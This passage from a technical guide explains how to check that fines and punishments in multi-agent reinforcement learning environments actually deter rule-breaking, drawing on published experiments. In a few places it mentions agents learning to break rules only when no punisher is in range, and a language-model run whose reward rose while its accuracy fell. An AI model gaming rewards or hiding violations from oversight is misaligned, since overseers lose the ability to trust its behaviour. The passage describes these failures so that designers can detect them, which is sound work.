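The method nevertheless trained useful teams. Over 200 training steps in a mix of 147 environments, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The trained model did better with eight hires than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points. On a test of advanced mathematical proofs, it scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% with the team. Two other models, which had not trained in this kind of organisation, mostly did worse when placed in one.

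Much of the benefit came from producing more text. When Zarov and colleagues made a single agent write as many tokens as the team, it recovered about four fifths of the gain on the benchmarks where the team had done better. They estimate that the team reached similar scores in about a third of the time. They didn't train a single agent with the same computing power, and they say the method needed large batches because one advantage has to cover so many tokens and agents. The gains suggest that a shared advantage can carry enough information to improve a team's results, but they don't establish that it can teach one agent to stop a particular violation.

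The researchers also tested the model in a public goods game. Without punishment, average contributions peaked at 81% of what agents had, fell to 31% later in training, and ended at about half. With a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. The model was not trained on this game's payoffs, so the difference reflects only how it responds to a sanction it can read about.

### Penalties whose cause the agent cannot see

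An agent may receive the right penalty and still be unable to tell what it was for. The closest evidence comes from experiments on benefits rather than penalties. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, placed two agents in a small grid with one key and a door for each agent. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 once both doors are open. To earn the shared reward, the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other has already used it and left it there.

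Each of the nine algorithms tested had ten runs, with 32 copies of the environment and 10,000 episodes per copy. With all nine, the agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents acting at random. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help.

The researchers then added each agent's last action to its observations. Combined with the network's memory, this let the agent keep track of having dropped the key. Agents using a plain policy-gradient method now did much better than random, though their success varied widely. The other three algorithms still failed. In a 2026 version of the study by Malenfant and Richards, agents that received their last eight actions also did well, but shuffling those actions brought success close to zero.

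Hidden penalties may cause the same difficulty as hidden gifts, though this is an inference. A fine that arrives long after a violation, with nothing in the agent's observations to connect the two, poses a similar problem. A plain policy-gradient learner can still learn from the fine without that connection, because its buffer stores the violation and the fine in the same episode, and over many episodes the two will occur together more often than chance. But the gradient estimate will be noisy, and a value network without a record of the violation can't predict the fine. Hidden penalties may still be easier to learn from than hidden gifts, since a gift leads to reward only if another agent has learned to use it.

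The 2026 version includes one test with a penalty. Agents lost reward for every step they held the key after opening their door (0.5 per step according to the text, 1 according to a figure caption). This was supposed to make them drop the key, but they seemed to avoid it altogether.

This is probably because an agent choosing at random among its six actions would hold the key for about five more steps before dropping it. Even at the lower penalty, it would lose 2.5, five times the reward from its door, while an agent that never touched the key would lose nothing. Giving agents a single reward for dropping the key after use worked better, and success rose faster than with the original rewards.

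### When shared network weights matter

Agents often share one policy network, as they do in *Avalon-M1*, but this is different from sharing a reward. If each agent keeps its own reward and advantage, a fine still lowers the probability of the violation that caused it. Because the weights are shared, the fine also changes how the other agents act, which usually speeds up learning if they all face the same rule. Sharing weights doesn't fix a fine charged to the wrong agent, because the fine still has no connection to that agent's action. Giving each agent its own network also wouldn't restore an individual penalty that a common reward has averaged across the agents.

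Sharing a network matters when the rules differ between agents and the network's input doesn't identify the agent. Suppose two of the four agents are forbidden to take from the patch and the other two are allowed to. The compliance gap is +0.5 for the first pair and −1 for the second. The shared policy responds to the average, −0.25, so all four agents learn to take from the patch. Adding each agent's identity or role to its observation lets one network learn both behaviours. In *Avalon-M1*, each agent's role description and message history serve this purpose.

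The hidden-gifts experiments don't suggest that sharing policy weights was decisive. The policy-gradient agents that succeeded shared a policy network but had separate value networks. Independent PPO agents, which shared neither, failed in the basic task. Malenfant and Richards suspect that shared value updates contributed to the worst collapses, in which agents stopped opening even their own doors, by mixing one agent's rewards with noise from the other. They didn't test this by changing only which networks the agents shared.

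## Checking the sanction before any training

The program runs normally with most of these faults, so the designer has to look for them. This is easiest before training, when the designer can choose every action by hand and work out what reward each agent should receive. The checks below start with single rewards and work up to whole episodes, because a failure is easier to trace in a single reward.

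### What the standard interface tests cover

Anyone who builds an environment will probably run the tests that come with the library. PettingZoo's *Testing Environments* describes seven. They check that the environment follows the interface, gives repeatable results from a fixed seed, stops after the right number of cycles and displays properly, and they measure its speed. One test saves images of the agents' observations for a person to inspect, because the developers have found observations to be "a huge source of bugs". No test saves rewards for inspection or compares them with the amounts the rules call for. For a newly written environment, PettingZoo's *Tutorial* runs only the interface test, for a million cycles. A harvesting field that writes its fines to "infos" but never deducts them from the reward would pass, because h + 1 is a valid reward.

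Gymnasium, a library for single-agent environments, compares reward values in its checker. It resets the environment twice with the same seed, takes the same action each time and requires the two rewards to match. But the rewards also match if the fine is missing both times. The check takes only one step with one sampled action, so in the field the agent might never touch the forbidden patch. Gymnasium also advises users to test the environment without its wrappers, so the check would miss a wrapper that clips the fine.

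Gymnasium's environment checker descends from the one in Stable-Baselines3 (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.env_checker*), which requires the reward to be a number. For environments with an explicit goal, the Stable-Baselines3 checker also compares the reward with the output of the environment's own reward function. This would catch a step method that skips the reward function, but it would miss a fine that was left out of that function.

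These tests are still worth running first, because several of the checks below depend on seeding that works.

### Comparing rewards agent by agent

At every step, each agent's reward should equal its base reward minus its recorded fine. The base reward is what the agent would have received without the sanction, and it should not come from the code under test. A second copy of the environment, with the fine switched off and the same seed and actions, can supply it. In the field, the comparison takes two lines:

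```
for i in agents:
    assert abs(rewards[i] - (base[i] - fine[i])) < 1e-6
    assert fine[i] == (3 if actions[i] == "take" else 0)
```

The second line assumes the designer has set the detection probability to 1 for this test, so every violation must produce a fine of exactly 3 and nothing else may produce a fine. Without that line, the test would pass code that charged B for A's violation and also recorded B as the offender.

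Group totals can't replace this comparison. Suppose that the permitted harvest is 2 and the environment detects a violation by A:

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| A pays 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| B pays 3 by mistake | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| A pays 3, shared among all four | 0.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 9 |

The total is the same whether A or B pays. Adding a fine that the group shares doesn't change the total either, even though that fine deters.

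An exact test of rewards needs little code, as *test_env.py* from the foraging game lbforaging shows. It places two agents beside one piece of food and fixes their actions. If both collect the food, each must receive 0.5. If only the second does, the rewards must be 0 and 1. The rewards add up to 1 in both cases, so a test that checked only the total would still pass if the two results were swapped.

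The environment passes if every agent's reward matches the expected amount at every step, apart from rounding. In a turn-based game, the comparison should use the total reward an agent has accumulated since its last turn. If fines are delayed, the second line of the test has to look up past violations instead of the current action.

This check doesn't show whether a fine of 3 is large enough, and it covers only what happens inside the environment. It also doesn't suit sanctions that remove an agent, because the copy without the sanction soon reaches a different state. Those sanctions need the scripted runs described below.

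### Repeating the comparison in the training buffer

Next, the designer runs the same scripted episode through the full training program, stops before the first update and compares the rewards in the buffer. The training log is not a reliable substitute. A 2020 Stable-Baselines3 bug report, reposted by Lightrun as *`evaluate_policy` reports preprocessed reward, whereas `rollout/ep_rew_mean` is unprocessed*, explains that most of the library's algorithms logged the original environment's reward but trained on the reward the wrappers returned. The logging code was usually in the first wrapper, before any that changed rewards.

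In the report's example, an agent learning the Atari game Seaquest had an average reward of 87 in the training log and 52 in the evaluation. The average episode lasted about 2,160 steps in one and 527 in the other. The evaluation used clipped rewards and counted each lost life as the end of an episode. (The two figures also describe different play, since the agent was still choosing nearly all its training actions at random.)

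A log of this kind can overstate or understate the fine an agent receives. It could show a fine of 3 that a later wrapper had clipped to 1. If the designer had written the sanction as a late wrapper, the log would show no fine even though the agent received one.

Stored rewards may legitimately differ from the environment's, so the designer should write down the expected transformation before inspecting them. If a wrapper divides rewards by 3, a fine of 3 should lower the stored reward by exactly 1. If a wrapper divides by a running estimate, that estimate must stay frozen during the test. If RLlib has combined several steps into one record, the stored reward should match the sum over those steps.

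Time limits cause another legitimate difference. When a limit cuts an episode off, the code in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm* uses the estimated value of the final state to add the reward the agent might still have earned to the last stored reward. In a long episode, the designer can subtract this estimate or leave out the last step. In the harvesting field every episode has only one step, so if the end were recorded as a time limit, every stored reward would include an estimate of rewards from later steps that don't exist.

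An unusual fine, such as 3.17, makes it easier to find the fine's trace in the buffer and see which agent's record it is in and which action it is stored with. The learner passes if every stored reward matches the expected transformation and every fine is in the violator's record, either with the violation or later in the same episode. The check can't detect changes made after storage, such as when the learner computes a common reward itself or normalises advantages.

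### Running scripted violators and compliers

The next check measures returns. The designer writes one policy that always violates and another that always complies, and runs each with the sanction on and off. One agent follows these scripts while the other three always comply. Over 100 episodes in the harvesting field, that agent's total should be:

| Script | Sanction off | Sanction on |
|---|---|---|
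| Always complies | 100h | 100h |
| Always violates | 100h + 100 | 100h − 50 on average |

The violator gains 1 from each of its 100 violations. The environment detects each violation with probability 0.5, so it imposes 50 fines on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. Each fine is 3, so the fines total 150 on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and the violator's average net loss is 50. If the code is correct, the violator would come out ahead by chance in only about one test in 2,300.

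Both scripts are needed because a sanction can impose a loss on the violator without deterring violations. With the false-alarm rate of 0.2 from the earlier example, the violator would still end up about 50 below 100h, as it should, but the complier would end up about 60 below it, so the fault would show only in the complier's run.

Using the same seeds for the violating and complying runs keeps random variation in the harvest out of the comparison. If the harvest varied with a standard deviation of 2 per episode, the difference between a violating and a complying run with different seeds would have a standard deviation of about 32, which is too much to measure a gap of 50 reliably. With the same seeds, the standard deviation goes back to 15.

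Pairing can fail unnoticed when the harvest and the detection draw share a random number generator. The short program for the field draws a detection number only after a violation, so the violating run uses more random numbers than the complying run, and their harvests no longer match. Using a separate generator for detection avoids this.

**Why only one agent should violate.** The compliance gap holds the other agents' behaviour fixed. If they all switch to violating at once, the test measures something else, and some faults disappear. The next table gives the average change in an agent's total over 100 episodes, compared with a run in which everyone complies:

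| What the code does with a fine | One agent violates: its change | All four violate: change for each |
|---|---|---|
| Charges the violator 3 | −50 | −50 |
| Only logs it | +100 | +100 |
| Charges the next agent in the list 3 | +100 | −50 |
| Charges the other three agents 1 each | +100 | −50 |
| Charges the violator 3 and shares it among all four | −12.5 | +100 |

With four violators, both kinds of misdirected fine look exactly like the correct one, and the shared fine looks like no fine. In a game like Harvest, several violators would also exhaust the apples, so their returns would fall even without a sanction.

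**Swapping the labels.** The designer should repeat the test with each agent as the violator. In the earlier example, where the loop let C punish only agents ahead of it in the list, the compliance gap was +2 for A and B and −1 for D. The average over the three is +1, so the sanction would appear to pass comfortably despite the negative gap for D.

On a grid, making D the violator may also move the violation to another place, so a second version of the test swaps only the names. D takes A's starting position and actions, and A takes D's. Their returns should swap too. The *PettingZoo* paper describes a common reason they might not, which is that two agents try to enter the same square and the code gives it to whichever comes first in the list. If the environment breaks such ties at random, only the averages need to match. The designer should also repeat the test after an agent has left the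 game, since some indexing faults appear only then.

**Pass criteria.** With the sanction off, violating must have the advantage the designer expects, or there is no temptation to remove. With the sanction on, the complier's total should stay the same unless the design allows for false alarms, and the violator's total should be at least three standard errors below the complier's. The number of fines should be within three standard deviations of its expected value, which for 100 violations means between 35 and 65.

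A hundred violations are not always enough. If the patch regrows before the code looks for bare ground, as in an earlier example, the detection probability falls to 0.3 and the expected number of fines to 30. About one test in six would still count at least 35 fines and pass. With 400 violations, the limits are 170 and 230, and the faulty code averages 120 fines. When the group shares the fine, the gap is only 0.125 per violation, and the test needs about 730 violations before that gap equals three standard errors. For the rare fine of 150 with a detection probability of 0.01, it needs about 8,000.

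In longer episodes, the designer should also compute each return with the learner's discount factor, because a late fine can pass this check with undiscounted returns but fail it with discounted ones. The scripts test only two ways of behaving, and only in the situations they reach.

### Tabulating payoffs against what the others do

A scripted run measures the compliance gap for one arrangement of the other agents. Repeating the run with none, one, two and three of them complying gives the data for the Schelling diagram described earlier. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) labels the diagram's two curves R_c(ℓ + 1) and R_d(ℓ), where ℓ is the number of other agents who cooperate and the "+ 1" counts the agent itself.

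In the basic field, the gap is +0.5 however many others comply. To see a gap that varies, suppose that the agents do the policing. Each compliant agent catches each violator with probability 0.25 and fines it 3, at no cost to itself. Each violation also lowers every other agent's harvest by 0.5. An agent's expected returns are then:

| Others who comply | Complying | Violating | Compliance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
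| 0 | h − 1.5 | h − 0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | h − 1 | h − 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | h − 0.5 | h − 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | h | h − 1.25 | +1.25 |

Hughes and colleagues read such diagrams as showing that the number of cooperators tends to fall where defecting yields more reward and to rise where cooperating does. This field therefore has an equilibrium in which everyone complies and another in which everyone violates, like the stag hunt, where hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the others join in.

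Without fines, violating would earn 1 more reward than complying in every row. *OpenSocialJax* calls the advantage of defecting "fear" when few others cooperate and "greed" when many do. The policing removes only the greed, so violating still earns more when few others comply. If each of the others complies independently with the same probability, complying earns more on average only when that probability exceeds four ninths. Learners that start out complying less often than that could all settle on violating, even though the environment applies every fine correctly.

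The pass criterion depends on what the designer wants to claim. The gap must be positive in the last row if the claim is that compliance is stable once everyone complies, and in every row if the claim is that individual incentives favour compliance from any starting point.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* also defines a minimum viable coalition, the smallest number of cooperators who each do better than if everyone defected. In this field the minimum is all four agents, because three compliers would each get h − 0.5, the same as they would get if everyone violated. But an agent with two compliant neighbours does better by complying, so the coalition size doesn't show where the gap changes sign.

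Comparing compliers with violators within one run is a common mistake, because the two groups have different numbers of compliant neighbours and so belong to different rows of the table. With two of each, a complier has one compliant neighbour and a violator has two. Every agent in this field receives h − 1, which suggests a gap of zero, but a complier would gain 0.25 by switching to violation, and a violator would gain 0.5 by switching to compliance.

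The diagram also assumes that only the number of cooperators matters, not who they are. The designer can check this by changing which agents comply while keeping their number the same. When agents differ by design, each needs its own pair of curves, as *Fairness over Equality* (2026) draws them for asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemmas. If one agent in the basic field gained 2 from the patch and the others 1, its gap would be −0.5 and theirs +0.5. The average gap would be +0.25, even though that one agent would do better by violating.

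The table is harder to fill in for richer games, but also more necessary. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) points out that rules in games spread over space and time don't translate directly into the intended incentives. The human and simulated versions of its game had different settings, so the researchers checked both. They drew Schelling diagrams and tested whether contributing more was associated with a lower payoff for the individual and a higher one for the group. A designer can run the same test on logged episodes, but it is weaker than the table because it doesn't hold the other agents' behaviour fixed.

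Simple scripts can still provide a partial check. *OpenSocialJax* includes a hand-written greedy policy for its harvest game that eats apples as soon as it can. A restrained counterpart could leave any apple that has too few others nearby. A table built from these two scripts would miss a third strategy that beats both, such as violating only when no punisher is in range. Finding such strategies usually takes training.

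### Listing what each component contributes

The last of the five checks splits the return into its sources. For the basic field with a permitted harvest of 2, the averages per episode are:

| Component | Complying | Violating | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Fine | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Return | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

The fine makes up a third of the violator's total gains and losses, ignoring signs. If the permitted harvest were 100, the fine's share would be about 1.5%, but the gap would still be +0.5. A small share therefore means that the learner may struggle to notice the fine among other variation, but the fine may still deter violations. The last column shows whether it does.

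*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) describes a game in which one reward component far outweighed the others. Two agents paint tiles on a 10-by-10 grid and can lock a tile so that the opponent can't repaint it. Whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. The first version of the code was supposed to reward new locks, but it gave 0.05 for every existing lock at every step. Five locks held from step 50 to the end would yield 0.05 × 5 × 200 = 50. Gaining a tile gave 0.1, so gaining all 100 tiles would yield only 10.

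After 84,000 training episodes, the agent won 26.8% of games against an opponent that moved at random. The code had four other faults, and the later experiments didn't isolate the effect of the lock bonus, so we don't know how much it contributed to the low win rate. Singh reports returns as extreme as ±10,000. The faulty formula can't produce these on its own, because 100 locks held for 250 steps would give only 1,250.

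The same mistake could make a sanction ineffective. Suppose some tiles are off limits and an agent that locks one is fined 3 with probability 0.5. The corrected game gives 0.5 for a new lock, so the expected fine of 1.5 would outweigh the bonus. Under the faulty code, a lock placed at step 50 earns 10. The right agent would receive the full fine and still not be deterred, and listing the reward components would show why.

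Singh tested the game for fairness by running 1,000 episodes between two random players, and each won about half. This kind of test finds only faults that favour one player, so it missed the bonus, which went to both. The first version also decided the winner by comparing total rewards, so the faulty bonus distorted the measure of success. The number of tiles held, or in the field the number of violations, is a safer measure because it doesn't depend on the reward code.

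A reward component passes if its total for a known script matches a hand calculation. The scripts have to trigger every component at least once, since the bonus would never have appeared under a policy that never locked a tile. The designer also has to record each component separately in the environment. The *PettingZoo* paper notes that returning them separately to the learner would require a two-dimensional array of rewards, which would be hard to standardise.

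### Sanity checks from autonomous driving

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight checks for reward functions in general. They look for:

1. rewards for how to behave, instead of for outcomes, without a guarantee that these leave the best policy unchanged;
2. cases where people clearly prefer one course of events and the reward favours another;
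3. a tolerance for risk that people would not accept;
4. loopholes that a policy can learn to exploit;
5. outcomes that matter but are missing from the reward;
6. outcomes that the reward counts twice;
7. reward functions that the designer tuned by trial and error until the agents did well;
8. incomplete descriptions of the problem.

Failing any of the first four checks means the reward function has a problem, while failing any of the others is a warning. Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on learning to drive and examined ten in detail. Thirteen of the 19 rewarded particular behaviours, such as staying near the centre of the lane. For nine of the ten, they could compare a drive that crashes halfway with a car that stays parked, and seven of those nine reward functions scored the crash higher. By the paper's rough estimate, none of the nine required safer driving than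 that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one was for a racing video game, where that standard doesn't apply.

The designer can compare a violating episode with a compliant one, just as crashing was compared with parking. The paper's method for confirming a loophole makes this comparison more precise. The designer takes an episode that contains the unwanted behaviour, changes as little as possible to remove it, and checks which version has the higher return. In a simulation, the designer can replay an episode from the same seed and change only the violating action. If detection is random, this requires many replays.

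The check on risk tolerance uses an indifference point, the probability at which a gamble is worth exactly as much as a safe alternative. In the field, compliance is the safe alternative and violation is the gamble, so with a detection probability p,

h = p(h − 2) + (1 − p)(h + 1),

which gives p = 1/3. The designer can compare this with the detection rate in the scripted runs. A rate of 0.5 leaves some room for error, while the 0.3 of the regrowing patch is already too low.

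When a sanction both fines agents and removes them, as the second hit does in Vinitsky and colleagues' games, the lost harvest may deter them on its own. Removing the fine would then change nothing, and a researcher would be wrong to credit it with the agents' restraint.

Knox and colleagues recommend that rewards added for behaviour leave the best policy unchanged. A sanction that leaves it unchanged has failed, so their check has to be reversed. Their advice to define the addition separately from the rest of the reward, and to report returns with and without it, still applies. They compute returns without discounting because they want to judge the task rather than a particular learner, but the calculation for a sanction should include the learner's discount factor.

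All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and length of training used to tune it, and the same is true of a fine that a designer raises until trained agents comply. Knox and colleagues also discuss the objection that a heavy collision penalty can teach a poor driver not to move. They suggest setting the final penalty in advance and raising the learner's penalty towards it as driving improves. The same approach might suit fines that put agents off their task, as in *NormGym*.

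One study looked closely at ten publications and found that only one fully reported its reward function, discount factor, conditions for ending an episode and time-step length. To recompute a compliance gap, a reader needs the first three, as well as the detection probability and the delay before a fine arrives.

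## Testing with trained agents whether the sanction works

After the scripted runs, the next step is to train agents and see whether they comply. Violations can fall for reasons unrelated to the fine, so a decline alone doesn't show that the fine works.

### Why training curves mislead

In a game like Harvest, agents that strip the field by the middle of an episode can't over-harvest in the second half, so violations per episode could fall because the agents had become greedier. Counting violations per opportunity, such as per step an agent spends within reach of a protected apple, removes this effect.

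A decline in exploration can produce a similar curve. Many learners act at random some of the time, and less often as training goes on. Suppose agents on a grid enter a forbidden patch only through random moves. If random moves fall from 20% to 2% of the total, violations fall about tenfold, with or without a fine. Testing saved copies of the agents at one fixed level of randomness avoids this problem.

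Agents may also learn to violate when no punisher is in range. A log that counts only detected violations would then show steady improvement, so the count has to come from the full state of the game.

Returns are no easier to interpret, because the other agents are learning too. In the earlier example where compliant agents police the field, a complier's return rises by 1.5 if the other three switch from violating to complying, even if its own behaviour stays the same. Reward can even move opposite to the result that matters. *What Broke & Why* mentions a language-model run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

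Finding no effect can also be misleading. A researcher who sees as many violations with the sanction as without it may conclude that the agents don't respond to norms, when in fact the penalty never changed what they learned from.

### Separating the charge from everything around it

The basic experiment trains some agents with the sanction on and others with it off, using paired seeds so that both conditions start from the same random numbers. This pairing also makes it easy to test whether fines reach the learner. If the code is fully repeatable and the detection draw has its own random number generator, the two runs stay identical until a fine changes an update. If they still match to the last digit after thousands of logged fines, the fines aren't reaching the learner.

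A difference between the runs is weaker evidence, because something other than the sanction may have caused it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists nondeterminism in graphics processors among the sources of variation between runs. The designer should therefore first check that two runs with the sanction off match.

Switching a sanction off often removes more than the fine, such as a time-out or a mark that other agents can see. A logged-only condition isolates the effect of the fine. The environment still detects each violation, logs the fine and shows any mark, but deducts nothing. Agents in the harvesting field should break the rule in this condition, as they do with the sanction off, and comply only when the environment charges the fine. If they also comply in the logged-only runs, something other than the fine is deterring them.

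If agents violate in all three conditions, testing a very large fine helps to distinguish a weak sanction from a broken one. Raising the fine from 3 to 30 should raise the gap in the field from +0.5 to +14, and violations should nearly disappear. If they don't, a steep fall in the returns in the training buffer suggests that the fine is reaching the wrong agents, while little or no change suggests that it is missing, clipped or refunded.

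This test has limits. If agents learned from only a tenth of the fine, a fine of 30 would still deter violations, although a fine of 3 would not. Even a large fine won't deter violations that nobody detects, for example because the agents have stopped punishing. It can also deter agents from the task itself, as the penalties in *NormGym* did. An agent that stops harvesting commits no violations, so the designer should check that permitted harvesting continues.

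Agents may not comply even when they receive the full penalty. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robots that earn reward for a task and incur costs for unsafe behaviour. One method subtracts the costs from the reward. It kept average costs within the limit in seven of eight environments at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest. These were single-agent tasks, so the failures can't be due to peer punishment or other learners.

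In the last of these experiments, the designer looks for profitable violations that nobody has scripted. After training, the designer freezes the policies of three agents and retrains the fourth from scratch. Because the frozen agents no longer learn, the fourth agent's final return estimates the return of its best response to their policies.

To turn this into a compliance gap, the designer trains the fourth agent twice, once free to violate and once with the forbidden action blocked in code. If the free agent violates and earns more reward than the blocked one, violating is the better strategy against those opponents, even if the original group complied. If it earns no more, the evidence is weaker, because training may have missed a violation that would have earned more. Repeating the training from several starting policies, including one that always violates, reduces this risk.

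The result also depends on when in training the designer freezes the other agents. In the policing example, the gap is +1.25 against three compliers and −1 against three violators. Using agents frozen at the end of training tests whether compliance would last, while using agents frozen at the start tests whether a learner had any reason to begin complying. Agents that rarely meet a violation late in training may also have stopped punishing, which a retrained agent would discover.

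### Raising the fine step by step

A dose-response test trains fresh agents at each of several fines to find the fine at which violations stop. In the field, a violation gains 1 and the environment detects half of all violations, so violating should no longer increase expected reward at a fine of 2. If violations stop at a different fine, the difference can help identify what has gone wrong. The table shows the compliance gap at several fines. The rows with a delay assume longer episodes and a discount factor of 0.99.

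| What happens to the fine | Fine of 1 | 2.3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives intact | −0.50 | +0.15 | +0.50 | +1.00 | +4.00 | 2 |
| All four agents share it | −0.63 | −0.14 | +0.13 | +0.50 | +2.75 | 2.67 |
| Arrives 50 steps late | −0.70 | −0.30 | −0.09 | +0.21 | +2.03 | 3.31 |
| Returns to the violator after 25 steps | −0.89 | −0.74 | −0.67 | −0.56 | +0.11 | 9.0 |
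| Learner clips it to 1, separately from the gain | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | none |
| Only the log records it | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | none |

The most useful fines to test are those that would deter under one explanation but not under another. For example, a fine of 2.3 deters if it arrives intact but not if the group shares it, and a fine of 3 deters if the group shares it but not if it arrives 50 steps late.

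Different faults can have nearly the same threshold. The threshold is 3.33 if regrowth hides some violations and lowers the detection probability to 0.3, and also if the environment detects half of all violations but wrongly fines compliers 20% of the time. The 50-step delay has a threshold of 3.31, which is too close to distinguish from 3.33 in practice. Counting the fines that violators and compliers receive would reveal the first two faults. Changing the learner's discount factor would move the threshold only if the fine arrives late.

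A threshold near 1 also indicates a fault, even though the sanction looks stronger than planned. The code may be charging each fine twice or detecting every violation.

When no fine deters the agents, the stored rewards should show whether the learner clips the fine or never receives it. Dividing every reward by 10 before any clipping, then watching the agents' behaviour, can also help to tell these cases apart. If the learner clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1, a fine of 3 now falls within that range and deters again, while a fine that is only recorded in the log still has no effect.

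Real curves don't drop sharply at the threshold. Many learners receive a small bonus for keeping their choices random. If this bonus is τ times the entropy of the policy, a standard measure of randomness, the best policy for a choice between two actions violates with probability

1/(1 + e^(gap/τ)).

With τ = 0.1, an agent in the field would violate 73% of the time at a fine of 1.8, 50% at a fine of 2, 27% at 2.2 and under 1% at 3. The threshold is therefore the fine at which the agent violates half the time, and some violations continue above it. Some learners instead make a fixed share of their choices at random. If that share is 10%, the violation rate can't fall below 5% at any fine.

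Noise matters most near the threshold, where the gap is small. At a fine of 3, the gap exceeds three standard errors after about 80 violations, but at 2.2 this takes about 1,100. Short runs at fines near 2 may therefore stay close to the violation rate they started with. Each fine also needs its own runs, because agents that have settled on one behaviour rarely try the other, and raising the fine during a single run would distort the results further.

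### An experiment with taboo berries

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained populations of 12 agents under a set of controlled conditions. Eight agents play in each 1,000-step episode. Each berry an agent eats earns it a reward of 4. One of the 24 berry colours is poisonous, and starting 100 steps after an agent eats a berry of that colour, each further berry earns it only 1. Agents can also fire a beam that subtracts 20 from the reward of the agent firing it and 35 from the target's.

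The three conditions differ in which berries are taboo:

- With no rules, no berry is taboo.
- With the "important rule", eating a poisonous berry marks the agent. Others can see the mark, but the agent itself can't. Hitting a marked agent pays the user 35, for a net gain of 15, and removes the mark.
- With the "silly rule", the same applies to the poisonous berry and to one harmless berry.

The researchers trained 15 populations under each set of rules and five with no rules. Agents learned to avoid the poison under either set of rules, but not without rules. Once the initial learning was over, groups with rules also earned more total reward than groups without them, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment.

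A null result can come from a penalty that arrives in full but is too hard to learn from. The failure without rules is an example, because the poison is itself a delayed penalty, and probably a large enough one. An agent that eats a berry every ten steps loses 0.3 per step once the poison takes effect. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, that loss amounts to about 11 when the agent eats the berry, compared with the 4 it gains. But the agents trained on sequences of 100 steps, and the loss always began after the end of the sequence that contained the berry, so only the value estimate could connect the berry to the loss. An agent that was going to eat more poisonous berries anyway also had little to gain from skipping one.

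A hit from the beam can follow much sooner. Eating the harmless taboo berry gains an agent 4 and a hit loses it 35, so eating the berry lowers its reward on average if more than about one violation in nine leads to a hit.

In the same study, the time that agents spent marked fell steadily during training. This could have meant that they were breaking fewer taboos, or that others were hitting them sooner and so removing their marks. Köster and colleagues distinguished the two by counting the taboo berries eaten. Hits on marked agents first rose, then fell at the same time as the number of taboo berries eaten, so agents seem to have learned to punish before they learned to comply.

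To test what individual agents had learned, they then copied agents from 20 points in training, switched off learning and placed each copy alone in a room with a single object for up to 30 steps. Agents trained under the rules avoided the poisonous berry there too. An agent that had only learned to break the taboo out of others' sight would have eaten the berry, so this test helps to rule out evasion.

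The study's main result came from comparing the two sets of rules. Adding the pointless taboo raised the group's total reward in the middle of training, apparently because it gave agents more practice at punishing. The researchers divided training into ten periods and found a significant difference in three (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022). The first two remained significant after correction for ten comparisons.

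The evidence for the explanation is less consistent. Under the important rule, populations that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later, with a correlation of −0.79. Under the silly rule, the correlation was −0.39 (p = 0.15). An earlier manuscript, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), reports a correlation of −0.5 (p = 0.057) for the same comparison.

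The design has limits as a test of sanctions. The environment identifies violators and gives agents a large bounty for punishing them, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that punishment would arise without it. The condition with no rules removes the taboo, the mark and the bounty together. A version in which hitting a marked agent still rewarded the punisher but took no points from the target would show how much of the effect comes from the 35-point loss. Poison also harms only the agent that eats it, so following the important rule doesn't require agents to give up anything for the group. Agents also learned to avoid the harmless taboo berry, which is better evidence of deterrence because eating it earned 4 points.

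### Harsher fines and more frequent rule changes

*Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency* (Cheang, José and Sichman, 2025, COINE workshop) varies the size of the fine directly. Five players take turns consuming a shared resource, up to 1,500 units at a time. After each round, the resource grows by 0.3R(1 − R/50,000), where R is the amount left. A separate learning agent, the regulator, sets a consumption limit and a multiplier for the fine for exceeding it. Its reward is the players' combined reward.

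In one experiment, the researchers fixed the multiplier at 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 and let the regulator choose only the limit. Over ten runs per multiplier, total consumption tended to settle higher with multipliers of 2 and 3 than with 0.5 and 1. Letting the regulator also choose the multiplier brought no noticeable benefit.

This looks like a dose-response curve with a threshold between 1 and 2. That would make sense if the fine equals the multiplier times the excess consumption. At 0.5, a player would keep half of its excess, at 1 it would keep none, and above 1 it would take a net loss. The paper does not specify the formula, so this is a guess.

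The experiment can't settle the point, because it measured total consumption, not violations. The regulator was also learning the limit in every condition, so a harsher fine could have changed the rule as well as compliance with it. A multiplier of 0 would have been a useful control. Cheang and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern continues at multipliers above 3.

A second experiment varied how often the regulator acted. When it acted every 50 player steps, consumption reached about 600,000 per episode, the highest of the four settings, and then dropped by about a third, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. When it acted every 500 steps, consumption never got as high as in the runs where it acted more often.

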